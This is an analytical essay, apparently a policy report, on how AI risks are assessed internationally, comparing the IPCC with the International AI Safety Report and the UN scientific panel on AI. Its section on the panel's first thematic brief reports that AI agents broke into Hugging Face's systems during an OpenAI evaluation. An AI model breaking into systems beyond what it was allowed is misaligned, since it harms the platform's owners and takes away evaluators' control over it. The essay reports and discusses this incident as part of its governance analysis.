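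The record partly supports the second premise. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) says that IPCC assessments formed the scientific foundation of the Paris Agreement, and the negotiating documents show that they contributed to its temperature goal. But many climate scientists already agreed on the basic problem before governments founded the IPCC. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, begins the story with scientists' meetings at Villach in 1980 and 1985. AI researchers are more divided. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award with Yann LeCun, have warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and LeCun has dismissed the idea. An assessment could describe that disagreement fairly, but it would give negotiators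 less to build on than an agreed finding.

The third premise depends largely on what counts as "similar". Suleyman and Schmidt wanted computer scientists and researchers, not diplomats or political appointees, to lead the panel. If governments accept the IPCC's findings partly because they have a role in approving them, the proposal relies on the IPCC's reputation but omits one of the reasons for it.

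Suleyman and Schmidt also expected the panel to be "cheap to run". The IPCC is cheap partly because host governments and universities pay many of the people who work on its reports. An AI panel would be as cheap only if other institutions paid for as much of its work.

### Five conditions

The IPCC has worked under conditions that a new body may lack. Five seem especially important, and the table gives a rough judgement of whether each subject met them in 2025 and 2026.

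| Condition | Climate | Biodiversity | Chemicals | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large public literature | Yes | Yes | For some substances | Yes, but uneven |
| Change slow enough for cycles of several years | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Evidence not held mainly by the assessed industry | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No |
| A treaty or negotiation waiting for findings | Yes | Yes | Yes, several | Barely |
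| Governments willing to pay | Partly | Partly | Not yet clear | Partly |

**Public literature.** The climate literature is growing exponentially, which makes it harder to synthesise, according to Al Khourdajie's *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*. Biodiversity also has enough published research for large assessments, and IPBES members did not cite a lack of it among their reasons for starting nothing new in February 2026. Most chemicals, by contrast, have little or no safety data to assess.

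Assessors of AI have a large literature to draw on. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, the main assessment outside the UN, has 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. However, much important AI research appears without peer review, so assessors have to check its quality themselves. The literature also has large gaps. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found in its first report that evidence on AI's impacts comes mainly from high-income, English-language settings, so a minister in Senegal may find no papers about Senegal among hundreds of relevant ones.

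**Speed.** An IPCC cycle can take more than six years because its main physical findings seldom go out of date in that time. IPBES's 2019 global assessment is also still useful, and the next one is not due until 2028. The harm that lead and mercury do to children does not change from year to year either, though new pollutants can appear faster than a panel can assess them.

AI capabilities can change substantially within a single assessment cycle. The UN panel cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow three- to eightfold in a year. Even at the slower pace, it would grow about 35-fold over an IPBES assessment cycle, which Oweke puts at three years.

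Figures can become outdated quickly. The panel's own report records that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. An assessment that used the first figure and took two years to write would have been badly out of date by publication.

Some questions about AI take longer to answer. The UN panel contrasts American data, in which young workers in occupations exposed to AI lost ground, with Danish data that show almost no effect on jobs or pay. Researchers will need several years to explain that difference, and an annual report could do little more than repeat that the answer is uncertain. Faster reports also leave less time for checking. Oweke notes that the long IPCC and IPBES cycles, despite their faults, allow extensive review of drafts.

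**Access to evidence.** Public agencies and universities collect most of the evidence on climate. A greater concern for the IPCC is losing government support, since the United States, which is withdrawing, has hosted the centre that distributes its climate data. In the February 2026 dispute over biodiversity, governments kept figures on harmful finance by sector out of the summary. The authors already had the figures, which companies had not withheld. Chemical manufacturers, however, hold a lot of information about their products, though some regulators can make them submit safety tests.

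AI is the worst case because companies control much of the evidence a panel would need. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and the UN panel found that companies largely design the methods used to evaluate their own systems. Some laws require disclosure, but government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. A panel could review every public paper on a model and still miss the most worrying result. Suleyman and Schmidt hoped that a trusted panel would encourage companies to be open even before any law required it. That may happen, but the more damaging a result is, the less reason a company has to volunteer it.

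Assessments of climate, biodiversity and chemicals can inform negotiations under existing treaties, but AI has no comparable global treaty. The UN climate convention has a stocktake in 2028, and parties to the biodiversity convention have global targets to review. The chemicals panel has several treaties to serve, although it has not adopted procedures for taking their requests. For AI, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance discusses findings, and the AI panel's work will also feed into a 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement on technology, according to the United Nations.

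Prospects for a global agreement depend heavily on the United States, whose institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable models that the UN panel counted for 2025. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the United States opposed all multilateral initiatives on AI governance in September 2025. The response to the first full Dialogue, in July 2026, was more mixed. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the United States took part at working level and emphasised adoption and growth, while the European Union stressed the need for an independent scientific baseline.

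A new panel does not need an existing treaty. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, months before the General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate convention. An AI panel could also help prepare for negotiations, but governments may be less willing to discuss binding commitments on AI than they were on climate in 1990.

**Money.** Even the established bodies meet this condition only in part, because the IPCC and IPBES both spend more than they receive. The chemicals panel could not agree to open a trust fund in February 2026. For AI, the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* warned in 2025 that the UN's digital technology office had secured only a few posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding, and that technology companies could use donations to gain influence. The British government has been more willing to pay, but for a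 report outside the UN.

AI clearly meets only the condition about literature, and even that with large gaps. This is a strong argument against copying the IPCC closely, but a weaker one against any assessment of AI, because a different design can address some of the unmet conditions. An annual report partly solves the problem of speed, and a law could give assessors access to company data, but no procedural rule can make governments want an agreement.

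### Competing designs

Designers have differed mainly over how much control to give governments. The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary expert group, proposed a scientific panel and a separate dialogue for governments in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) responded to an early draft of the resolution that eventually created such a panel.

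| Proposal | Scope | Who controls the text | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman and colleagues | Safety and security of AI | Experts | Regular reports |
| Pouget and colleagues: UN report | Many risks and benefits | Scientists and governments together | Every few years |
| Pouget and colleagues: separate report | Risks of advanced AI | Independent academics | At least yearly |
| UN advisory body | Capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties | Experts | Yearly, with shorter papers in between |
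| Morse and colleagues | Capabilities and risks, impacts, access, development goals | Experts, unless two-thirds of a council of states overrule them | Yearly, with working group reports every six months |

Pouget and colleagues recommended two reports because they thought one organisation could not satisfy every demand. Bringing in more governments wins support but slows the work. A wider scope attracts countries that care more about access to AI than about its dangers, but gives everyone more to argue about. Relying on peer-reviewed papers protects quality but excludes the newest company data. They therefore wanted the UN to involve governments, which it does best, and a smaller group of scientists to report quickly on advanced systems. The two would share experts and hold joint events, but each could publish without waiting for the other.

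One proposal for obtaining company data was to have trusted intermediaries collect sensitive information from firms and remove identifying or confidential details before passing it on. National AI safety institutes seemed suitable because they already work with developers. Without a legal duty to report, however, the intermediaries would receive only what companies were willing to share in confidence.

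Morse and colleagues proposed a body designed to work quickly while still involving governments. A council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly, would approve both a committee of independent experts and its annual report. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority. They rejected the IPCC's consensus rule because long negotiations would be unworkable for a yearly report, and pointed out that the General Assembly already decides important questions by a two-thirds majority.

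If all 40 states voted, changing a sentence would take 27 votes, so one objector could no longer delete a finding that everyone else accepted. But 27 states could also change a sentence against the experts' wishes. By custom, IPCC authors can veto statements that the evidence does not support, and the proposal gives its experts no equivalent power. Approving the whole report would take the same majority, so 14 states could still block it. A better version would let states record dissent or withhold their approval but leave the wording to the experts.

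Morse and colleagues would limit industry's role by keeping people with current industry ties off the main committee, allowing up to three in each working group, and consulting companies through an advisory council. Velasco and colleagues also want faster reports and a mixture of academic, industry and local knowledge, with protection against conflicts of interest. These are sensible compromises, because the people who know most about a new model usually work for the company that built it.

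In August 2025 the General Assembly chose an AI panel of individual experts who report every year, without a council of states to approve the text. This is close to the advisory body's proposal and nearly the opposite of what Pouget and colleagues wanted from the UN. They warned that a scientist-led UN report might lack technical depth and fail to win governments' support. Their concern is still reasonable, but events since 2024 have made their alternative look less practical. With American opposition and a consensus rule, an IPCC-style AI panel might have struggled to begin work, as the chemicals panel has.

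### The International AI Safety Report

A separate report on advanced AI already exists. At Bletchley, about 30 governments agreed to support a scientific assessment of the most advanced systems, and the United Kingdom asked Bengio to lead it. The British government then published principles and procedures that, according to its February 2024 press release, took inspiration from bodies such as the IPCC.

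The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) borrowed the IPCC's neutrality on policy and its use of existing research, but not its governance. The chair appoints the writers and makes the final decisions on scope and wording. Sources must be high quality, but not all have to be peer-reviewed. Government nominees advise the chair and comment on drafts. If they still disagree with a near-final version, they can ask for a footnote or appendix recording their view.

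| Date | Publication | Occasion or subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | AI Seoul Summit |
| January 2025 | First full edition | AI Action Summit, Paris |
| October 2025 | First Key Update | Advances in capabilities and what they mean for risk |
| November 2025 | Second Key Update | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| February 2026 | Second full edition | AI Impact Summit, India |

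The first full edition came out about 15 months after the summit that requested it. The second followed a year later, with the two shorter updates in between to report important developments sooner. No IPCC or IPBES assessment has come out nearly this quickly.

The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had a writing team of more than 30 people, mostly from universities, research institutes and non-profit organisations. None listed a leading AI company as an employer. The secretariat had nine staff from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and five from Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. Britain commissions the report, provides most of its secretariat and holds the copyright.

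In 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed their report's scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the new UN panel, which has a broader remit. The first edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The change brought the report closer to the division of labour that Pouget and colleagues had recommended. Bengio and colleagues also used new forecasting research to describe several ways AI could develop by 2030. Governments might have found those scenarios difficult to accept if they had been required to approve the text.

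### What governments and companies can influence

The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that neither industry nor governments influenced the first edition's content. That is accurate if it means that neither could dictate the text, but both can influence it through comments, which the writers adopt where they think appropriate. Eighteen companies reviewed a draft of the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Industry and government representation also sometimes overlap. In July 2025, Japan's nominee to the government advisory panel was Sony's chief technology officer, according to the UK government membership list.

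Pouget and colleagues are also concerned that the British government set the first report's procedures on its own and gave the chair, Bengio, full editorial control. The report's balance therefore depends unusually heavily on one person, who has strong public views about AI's dangers. Ireland's nominee recorded a dissent to the interim report, calling its tone "excessively negative". The footnote rule worked as intended there, because readers could see the objection and the text remained.

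It also meant that the United States could leave without stopping the work. A lawyer from its Commerce Department was still on the advisory panel in July 2025, but the 2026 edition lists nominees from 29 countries, not including the United States. Bengio said that the American government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final version. Under the IPCC's consensus rule, an objection from the country with most of the leading developers could have delayed or weakened the summary. Here, the American refusal only reduced the report's political weight somewhat.

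### Use and future

Little is known about whether the report has changed any decision. Governments have presented it, including the interim version, at three summits, and members of the advisory panel are supposed to promote its findings at home. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* page, for example, summarises the second edition and names the Australians who contributed. India's technology minister wrote in a foreword that the report was meant to help countries shape their strategies. This is evidence that governments have shared and welcomed the report, but an evaluator would still need to find a law or policy that officials wrote differently because of it.

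The UN panel is probably the Safety Report's most important user so far. The panel's report and the Safety Report both describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for firm evidence about AI may act too late, while those that move early may adopt measures that do not work. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and at least three more of the panel's 40 members have advised the Safety Report. Sharing experts saves time and helps prevent needless contradictions, but it also makes agreement between the two reports weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

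The International AI Safety Report still has no permanent host. In 2025 Britain promised to provide the secretariat until countries agreed on a permanent host, and in February 2026 the Office of the Chair said the secretariat was still in the UK AI Security Institute. Pouget and colleagues had compared three possible hosts. They judged a network of national AI safety institutes less likely to suffer from political disputes, but too small and wealthy to represent the world. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had the best record of producing technical reports every year, but China is not a member. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations, scored well on independence and inclusion but lacked secure funding.

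None of the three is an obvious replacement, and staying in Britain has advantages while the British government remains committed. The institute has technical staff who would be hard to replace, and the report has kept to a yearly schedule. But no treaty or trust fund supports the report, so if a future British government lost interest, other countries would have to find a new secretariat quickly or let the series end.

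## The United Nations panel on AI

The UN panel on AI has a formal mandate, which the International AI Safety Report lacks. The General Assembly created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The resolution is only four pages long and also sets up the annual Global Dialogue, so it covers who sits on the panel and what it publishes, but little about how members should work.

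### What the resolution provides

The table goes through the parts of the UN General Assembly text that concern the panel.

| Clause | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | The panel covers only the non-military domain | How to treat systems with both civilian and military uses |
| Paragraph 1 | 40 members serving in a personal capacity for three years; one summary report a year; thematic briefs when the panel thinks them necessary; two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs | Peer review, dissent and reappointment |
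| Paragraph 2 | Candidates disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members keep doing so | Whether anyone publishes the disclosures or acts on a conflict |
| Paragraph 3 | An open call, a list from the Secretary-General and appointment by the Assembly; no UN employees | How to weigh expertise against balance |
| Paragraph 10 | The Secretary-General arranges a secretariat "within existing resources and mandates" | Which UN office leads it |
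| Paragraph 11 | States, companies, foundations and others may give money, and their contributions are public | Whether "public" includes amounts; any limit on donors |
| Paragraph 12 | The Assembly may decide in its 82nd session whether the terms of reference continue | What happens if it decides nothing |

Most of the other paragraphs concern the Dialogue. One gives the panel's 2027 report a definite use, because it requires the co-chairs of that year's Dialogue to hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI.

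The Secretary-General, António Guterres, has spoken as if the panel's mandate were wider than it is. In February 2026, when a reporter raised the use of AI in Gaza, he replied that weaponisation was a major concern and that he hoped the panel would clarify what was happening, according to the United Nations transcript. The panel has kept to its narrower mandate. Its first report leaves out autonomous weapons and covers chemical and biological misuse only outside the military domain. The line between military and non-military is easier to apply to users than to AI systems, since a model that could help a terrorist group design a pathogen could also help an army.

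### What the negotiators disagreed about

Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains how several of the gaps arose. Developing countries wanted a loose channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Developed countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

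The final text is closer to the developed countries' position, because governments can offer views and nominations but neither the panel nor the Secretary-General has to follow them.

Governments agreed more easily that the panel needed protection from large technology companies, though the resolution also encourages companies to donate. Negotiators also wanted some distance between the panel and the UN, because UN agencies compete for digital mandates and shrinking donations. The negotiators could not agree on detailed operating principles, so they settled for a brief reference to independence, scientific rigour, a range of disciplines and inclusive participation.

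### The appointment vote

The UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries between 25 September and 31 October 2025, according to its *FAQ* on the panel. About one applicant in 65 got a place. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) reviewed the candidates, according to the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*.

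The Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that governing AI was not for the UN to dictate. Under the chemicals panel's practice, an objection from a single large country could have stopped the appointments. The Assembly can decide by majority, so the American objection did not stop them and only recorded that the country with the most leading AI developers opposed the panel.

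Two Americans are members anyway, in their personal capacity. China and Germany also have two nationals each, and 34 other countries have one. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, and their terms run until 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. At a virtual meeting on 3 March, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

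### Working methods, peer review and dissent

The AI panel, unlike the IPCC and IPBES, has no plenary to adopt its rules of procedure, so its co-chairs and vice-chairs have to work them out without guidance from governments or the resolution, as Oweke points out. Guterres gave members a few months to establish their methods, set priorities, form working groups and deliver an assessment, according to his remarks in the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. The panel does not appear to have published any rules of procedure since. Outsiders know about its methods mainly from its publications and its co-chairs' remarks.

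**Peer review.** The resolution commits members to "meeting, drafting and reviewing" and lets them consult outside experts informally. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes intensive exchanges among members and says wider consultation will follow, but it does not describe any formal outside review before publication. Its first thematic brief came out in September as an "advance unedited version", and Guterres then invited experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it. Review after publication can work if the panel shows what it has changed, though officials who download the brief early may never see the corrections.

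According to the report's disclaimer, the content represents a "broad consensus", and the panel does not expect any member to endorse every point. At the launch, Ressa described a stricter rule, calling the report "the minimum we all agree on" (transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*).

The difference matters for any contested finding. Suppose 35 members think a risk is likely and five think it is not. Under Ressa's rule, the panel would have to drop the finding or soften it until the five could accept it, while under the disclaimer's rule it could keep the finding over their objections. Readers would not learn about the split in either case, and the panel has announced nothing like the dissenting footnotes in the International AI Safety Report.

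Ressa also said that members had built "toward the center" and that contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She concluded that the report expressed the minimum level of their concern. That is plausible for claims about danger, but the same negotiation could also have weakened claims about benefits.

Panel members disclose their interests to the UN. As UN "experts on mission", they have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. When its report came out, the panel had published neither members' individual declarations nor a rule on when a member must stand aside.

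### The preliminary report

The panel published its report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first full Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. Members had met more than 60 times online and once in person, for three days. The in-person meeting was in Madrid in April, according to the panel's website. Ressa said they wrote the report in "about a month and a half", which is less time than the IPCC normally gives experts to review a first draft. The report uses data up to May.

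The UN had promised an "inaugural annual report" for the Dialogue. The panel called the document it produced "preliminary", and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a press release from the United Nations (2026). The label was sensible for work done so quickly, but it means the panel has yet to show its normal process.

The report covers seven domains:

- AI science and its likely direction;
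- uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
- the economy;
- security, systems and the environment;
- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, individual autonomy and child safety;
- management, governance and reliability.

These fit the resolution's broad phrase "opportunities, risks and impacts". Members say they concentrated on "some of the most pressing" issues within them, but don't explain how they ranked those issues. Readers have only the finished chapters, whereas IPCC readers can also look up the outline that governments approved.

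The panel lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Researchers can measure savings on existing tasks better than the value of new products, so they do not know whether productivity gains in individual jobs will add up to growth across an economy. Current studies do not support a clear conclusion about AI's effect on employment. AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but the size of the danger from non-state groups is poorly understood. Researchers have no standard way to measure AI's environmental effects over its whole life cycle. The panel also found little evidence on the full effects of the AI supply chain, on whether governance measures work, and on how individual use of AI adds up to changes in society.

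This list may be the most useful part of the report for a research ministry because it identifies work that governments could fund. Some of the gaps will probably remain in 2027. Bengio told reporters that studies of employment take a year or two, and by then companies are using more capable systems than the ones studied.

The panel's plans include briefs on the environment, child safety and governance instruments, and possibly on uses of AI in courts, financial markets and space. The panel will also take account of the Dialogue's results and "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". The resolution gives governments no power to set tasks. If the panel routinely accepts tasks from them anyway, governments will gain an influence over its agenda that developing countries failed to win in the negotiations.

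### Staying out of policy

At the launch, a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. The co-chairs replied that recommendations were not their job. Bengio argued that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. People who had seen that process had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart.

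An AFP reporter objected that the IPCC had spent decades describing climate science and "it didn't work". Bengio answered that the Dialogue exists to find agreement on policy, and that scientists can argue for policies elsewhere, as he and Ressa both do. This division of labour is reasonable, but when Bengio warns a government about AI, officials have to work out whether he is reporting the panel's findings or giving his own opinion.

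The report does not always keep to the limit. It calls platforms for structured dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "critical", and a UN-based platform "one promising option". A reader could fairly question the second judgement, since UN staff helped to prepare the report. Ressa said the report's strongest "directional claim" was that governments urgently need to shift from moderating content to changing the systems that spread it. That may be good advice, but it is advice about what to regulate.

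### The first thematic brief

On 21 September 2026 the panel published a brief on AI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the breach took place between May and July. The subject was not among the examples in the July report, so the panel had changed its plans. It published the brief within about two months of the breach ending, and no other body in the table of main assessment bodies is set up to respond so quickly.

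The brief separates what the incident established from what might happen with more capable systems. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence of safety. That is good practice, although the press release also described the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling".

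On the same day, members warned against apocalyptic language. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* quotes Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, as saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said experts still disagreed about the extrapolations. Fixed terms for confidence, like the IPCC's, would let readers see that distinction in each finding.

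### Who pays

The preliminary report acknowledges support from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund created with the fortune of eBay's founder. It gives no amounts and does not separate cash from in-kind support. Naming the donors only partly meets the resolution's disclosure requirement, because readers cannot tell whether one donor covered 5% of the costs or 95%.

The UN has not published the regular budget's share either. In February, a reporter asked Guterres how an organisation that was running out of money would support the panel "within existing resources". He replied that there would be many ways to find funding, but gave no figure. According to the report, the panel could not have done its work without its donors, so existing resources were evidently not enough.

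At the IPCC's rate of CHF 4,000 per journey, bringing all 40 members to Madrid would have cost about CHF 160,000. More than 30 were due to attend the Dialogue in Geneva, which would add at least CHF 120,000. These sums are small compared with the IPCC's budget, so even a modest gift could make one donor important. But these rough estimates exclude staff, and some members may have paid their own way or lived nearby.

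The UN's general finances have improved slightly. On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly agreed, as a trial, that the UN should return unspent money to members only when it has the cash. The change makes a cash shortage less likely to disrupt the staff whom UN bodies lend to the panel, but it provides no money for the panel.

### Who runs the secretariat

Accounts of ODET's role seem to conflict. Oweke writes that governments did not want to give it the secretariat and preferred to draw on experts across the UN, while Tech Policy Press places the secretariat within ODET. The resolution supports Oweke's account, since it does not name ODET and calls for the Secretary-General to use the whole UN system, including a working group of UN agencies on AI. Guterres then made Amandeep Singh Gill, his technology envoy, the coordinator. The preliminary report lists the resulting staff at the end.

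| Role | People | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 1 | UN technology envoy, who works with ODET |
| Coordination and support | 3 | ODET |
| Fundraising and logistics | 2 | ODET |
| Communications | 3 | ODET |
| Editing and drafting | 3 | UN University |
| Rapporteurs | 9 | UNESCO (3), ITU (2), UN human rights office (2), UN Industrial Development Organization (1), UN peace operations department (1) |

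ODET therefore coordinates the secretariat, raises its money and handles its publicity, but supplies none of the listed drafters or rapporteurs. The drafters answer to the panel for what they write and to the UN University only for administration. This arrangement partly satisfies the governments that wanted to keep ODET at a distance.

According to Oweke, they also wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help. The UN's own description adds "other substantive support as requested by the Panel". Members decide whether to request that support, and their findings don't need UN approval. But the 40 members have other jobs and a deadline of a few weeks, so they may depend heavily on whoever prepares the next draft.

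### Whether the panel is independent

Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues made the most detailed criticism in the Tech Policy Press commentary, a week after the report came out. They argue that the panel has not shown how it protects itself from capture, though they do not accuse anyone of capturing it. Dignum served on the advisory body that proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press has also received money from the Omidyar Network, as both disclose.

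Part of their concern is that governments could filter the text or set the panel's agenda. The resolution gives governments no formal power to do either, but it does give them influence over the panel's survival. The Assembly may decide whether the panel continues at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, and the panel will probably have published only one comprehensive report by then. Panel members who want it to survive have a reason to avoid offending a majority of states that year. The pressure is reduced because no single government can close the panel if the rest want to keep it, and because most panel members have jobs elsewhere.

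The criticism about conflicts of interest is stronger. According to Oweke, four of the 40 members hold their main post at a large American technology company. Their knowledge is valuable. The other 36 could outvote them, but the panel works by consensus, so a member whose employer built a system under discussion could hold out for softer wording. No published rule would require that member to leave the room.

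Tucker and colleagues compare three ways of handling declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Confidentiality alone would not make the AI panel unusual, but the panel has announced no committee to review declarations.

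In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assesses, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". Such ties do not establish that anyone changed a finding. Itemised declarations of interest would let outsiders distinguish serious conflicts from remote ones and protect members from unfair suspicion.

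The critics say the panel warns against developers evaluating their own systems but then relies on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them. The panel could hardly have avoided this, because independent evidence is scarce. Some of the panel's evidence does come from outside the companies. For example, the report cites METR, an independent evaluation group, on the growing length of tasks that AI can complete. Still, the panel could easily follow the critics' sensible suggestion to state who produced each important figure and how it allowed for any bias.

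They also find too much about frontier AI and catastrophe, and too little about the harms and inequalities of existing systems. The panel's topics do include child safety, labour markets and languages that AI serves badly. One example in the report is a machine translation into Tigrinya that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". The disagreement is therefore about emphasis, which readers could judge if the panel published how its members ranked topics. The first brief's focus on loss of control may strengthen the critics' impression, though a real incident was a good reason to write about it.

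The complaint about disagreement is the hardest to answer, because the panel describes its mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreement among scientists but says little about where its own members differ. Lack of time explains this in July 2026, but will be a weaker excuse in 2027.

Oweke accepts that independence has advantages but doubts that 40 scattered experts, most of them new to the UN and supported by competing agencies, can produce a credible report while inventing their own procedures. The best reply is that the AI panel published a report less than five months after its members took office, while the chemicals panel, whose governments insisted on settling the rules first, still has no rules. Oweke is right, however, that speed will not earn lasting trust unless the panel publishes its methods for selecting evidence and reviewing drafts.

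The current secretariat is harder to defend because Gill, who coordinates it, also promotes international cooperation on AI policy. In Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, an interview before a UN summit on AI safety in November 2026, Gill explained what the organisers wanted governments to do. Tucker and colleagues want a clear barrier between the panel's scientific work and ODET, and pooled funding instead of earmarked national gifts. The drafters' direct line to the panel is already a partial barrier. Moving fundraising and publicity away from ODET would extend it, but another UN body would have to take on the work.

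### What the panel could measure now

The panel could adopt three of the critics' five proposals without permission from governments: publishing a method for reaching conclusions, documenting deliberations, and showing disagreement. It could turn these into measures of its process by counting the outside comments it answered in public, the main findings with a stated level of confidence, and the disagreements it recorded. Members could also publish their declarations of interest without waiting for a UN rule.

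Speed is easy to measure too. The July report appeared one to two months after its last data, and the September brief about two months after the incident it covered. But the panel could improve its speed score by publishing carelessly, so it should also record accuracy by listing its main dated claims and reporting each year how many it had to correct.

Early signs of the panel's influence are inconclusive. On the day the brief came out, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control, but they had presumably negotiated it beforehand, so the published brief is unlikely to have caused it. Gill told Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned AI at the General Assembly in September 2026, compared with about 50 a year earlier, but attributed the rise to concern about incidents. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* reports that Bengio also addressed the Security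 Council that autumn, as the only speaker from outside industry and government. His appearance shows access to the Council, which is necessary for influence but does not demonstrate it.

A better test would track the effect of particular findings. The July report concludes, for example, that evaluators need to test the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, not just the model. The panel's staff could list the countries now drafting rules on AI testing, save the current drafts, and check in a year whether the wording changed and why. They should include countries where nothing changed.

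The panel could also test its central promise to let countries take part on an equal footing whatever their technical capacity. Its staff could ask officials at every country's UN mission ten factual questions about AI. They would have to do this before the 2027 report comes out, because they could not measure afterwards what the officials knew beforehand. They could then offer the missions briefings in a random order and repeat the questions when half had attended. With 193 member states, this could detect a fair-sized gain in knowledge, though not a small change in policy. If officials from countries without their own AI institute learned most, the panel would have good evidence of its value for the Assembly's 2027 review.
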